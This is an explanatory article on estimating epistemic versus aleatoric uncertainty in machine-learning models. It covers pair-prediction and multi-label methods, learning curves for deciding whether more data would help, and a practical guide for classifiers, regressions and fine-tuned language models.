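Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a network to predict two labels for each input and let it use the first when predicting the second. They call this cheating. For an input whose label distribution the network has learned, the first label adds nothing. Elsewhere it helps, and the size of the improvement gives the epistemic variance:

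variance = p(y) × [p(second label is y, given that the first is y) − p(y)]

For a trick coin, seeing heads raises the chance of another head from 50% to 100%, so the variance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The variance is zero for a fair coin.

"Experts Don't Cheat: Learning What You Don't Know By Predicting Pairs" proves that if a network's predictions of pairs are calibrated, then among inputs with the same output, the true probabilities have the mean and variance that the network reports. The mean and variance give a confidence interval for the true probability. If the network outputs 50% with a variance of 0.0001, at least 95% of such inputs have a true probability within 4.5 percentage points of 50%. Training on pairs encourages calibration but doesn't ensure it. With two classes, a held-out set of pairs can correct the intervals even for a badly calibrated model, although the paper's example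 used a million pairs.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs with at least 50 human labels each. They also made a harder version by adding classes and scrambling the centre of each photograph. The competing methods trained on the same two labels per photograph, but treated them as separate examples. A good method's estimated variance should match the actual squared error of its probabilities.

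| Method | Estimated variance | Actual squared error | Estimated variance, harder version | Actual squared error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, distance-preserving network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version of the photographs, but its estimate stayed the same. The pair method's estimate changed with the error, and the better variant of that method was as accurate as the ensemble on the original photographs.

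Johnson and colleagues applied a variant to text, training a small language model to make varied statements about the digits of π. They divided the probability the model gave a statement by the probability it gave the same statement after seeing it as a first answer. A ratio near 1 means that seeing the answer barely changed its probability. For a digit the model had not learned, "Sure, that's six" had a ratio of 0.25. For the same number of answers, filtering by this ratio left no more false statements than other filters did. Some ratios were far above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, so the guarantee held only roughly.

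### What more than two labels add

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to any number of labels, k. One of their methods adds a split to a classifier that someone has already trained:

1. Sort held-out inputs into groups with similar predictions.
2. For each input, record what share of its k labels fell in each class.
3. Use the whole group's collection of shares as the second-order distribution for any new input that falls in the group.

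If this collection matches the true label distributions in the group, the reported noise equals the group's average true noise. The proof makes no assumption about the data or the model class, so it covers misspecified models too.

The guarantee covers only averages, however. Suppose the classifier outputs 50% for every house on Ash Street, where each sale is a toss-up, and on Birch Street, where sales involve no randomness. If the streets have equally many houses and share a group, the reported noise is 0.35 nats for every house, but the true values are 0.69 on Ash Street and zero on Birch Street. Separate groups for the two streets would fix this, but someone has to think to create them. The guarantee also doesn't extend to inputs unlike the held-out ones.

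The number of labels needed per input depends on the measure of noise. Two labels give the averages of q and q², which are enough to compute the average of q(1 − q). Entropy also depends on higher powers of q. For example, two tosses of the same coin match 67% of the time in a bag with two-thirds fair coins and one-third trick coins, and also in a bag where half the coins land heads 21% of the time and half 79%. Two tosses per coin therefore cannot distinguish the bags, even though their average entropies are 0.46 and 0.52 nats.

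Collecting more labels per input also calls for more inputs. With ten classes, two labels can form 55 combinations and ten labels can form 92,378. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the error in the distribution of label shares is below 0.1, even in the worst case, the proof requires about 8,200 inputs per group with two labels each, or 13 million with ten. In their experiment, 5,000 photographs spread over 100 groups were enough for the noise estimates to improve as the number of labels per photograph grew, and the estimates were clearly better with more than two labels. Part of that gain probably came from the low entropy of small sets of labels.

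Some outcomes happen only once, such as whether a patient recovers from an illness. Other patients with identical records can substitute for repeats, but detailed records rarely match. Repeated labels are easiest to get when the label is someone's judgement, or when a small model learns to copy a larger one that can answer the same question many times.

### Leaving out the split

Many decisions need only the total uncertainty, such as how much money a lender should set aside for one loan when there is no time to gather more data. Modelers can check the total against held-out data, and reporting it alone avoids a claim about the split that they can't check this way.

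The direct way to find out whether more data would help is to add data and measure the improvement. Suppose a house-price model, with prices in thousands of pounds, has a held-out squared error of 65 after training on 250 sales, 45 after 500 and 35 after 1,000. The second doubling reduced the error by half as much as the first. If this pattern continues, another 1,000 sales will reduce the error by about 5, and no number of sales will bring it below 25. This method estimates the expected reduction in uncertainty using real data instead of the model's simulations.

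The remaining 25 may be noise or error that the model class cannot remove. For example, the curve for a constant fitted to a sine wave is flat almost from the start. This correctly indicates that more data won't help that model, but a better model would help a great deal.

Rare cases need their own curve, because an average over 6,000 terraces and 12 houseboats would hide any improvement on the houseboats. With only 12 sales, the houseboat curve will be too noisy to read, so the lender might buy 20 houseboat valuations, retrain the model with them, and test it on another 20 before paying for a hundred.

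A reported split could in principle give the same answer without the extra training runs. *JUCAL* suggests that the epistemic share on a small training set may show which tasks would gain from more data. It also warns that the numbers are noisy and hard to compare between datasets, and that they need much more testing.

### A short decision guide

For a classifier with one label per input, it makes sense to report calibrated total uncertainty and use a curve like the one above to decide whether to collect more data. If you need to rank cases by epistemic uncertainty, you can train an ensemble on resampled data and rescale it, but its aleatoric part shouldn't be presented as measured noise. You could then pay for a second, independent label on a few hundred held-out inputs. The rate at which the two labels disagree should match the noise from the variance split, summed over the classes and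 averaged over those inputs. With 500 inputs and a disagreement rate of 20%, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal that a model reports twice the true noise.

In a regression with repeated measurements, half the average squared difference between repeats estimates the noise variance. Subtracting this from the held-out squared error leaves the model's error. If the squared differences average 50 and the held-out error is 61, the noise variance is 25 and the model's error is 36. The model's λ can't change this noise estimate. A second model trained on the squared differences, as Lahlou and colleagues did in 2021, can estimate how noise varies between inputs, but its own settings need checking too. The repeats need to include every source of noise that matters, since two readings a second apart won't show a sensor's daily drift.

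For a fine-tuned large model that sorts text into classes, a reasonable choice is to fine-tune about five copies on different subsets of the data, from different base models if possible, and rescale their outputs with held-out labels. Copies of one base model share its mistakes and may disagree too little, as in de Jong and colleagues' test. For a model that writes free text, two people can independently answer some of the prompts, and the model can then be fine-tuned on the pairs of answers. Johnson and colleagues expect this to be easier for large models than methods that alter the network, but the language model in their test had only 19 million parameters. The resulting scores should be compared with checked answers before anyone relies on them.
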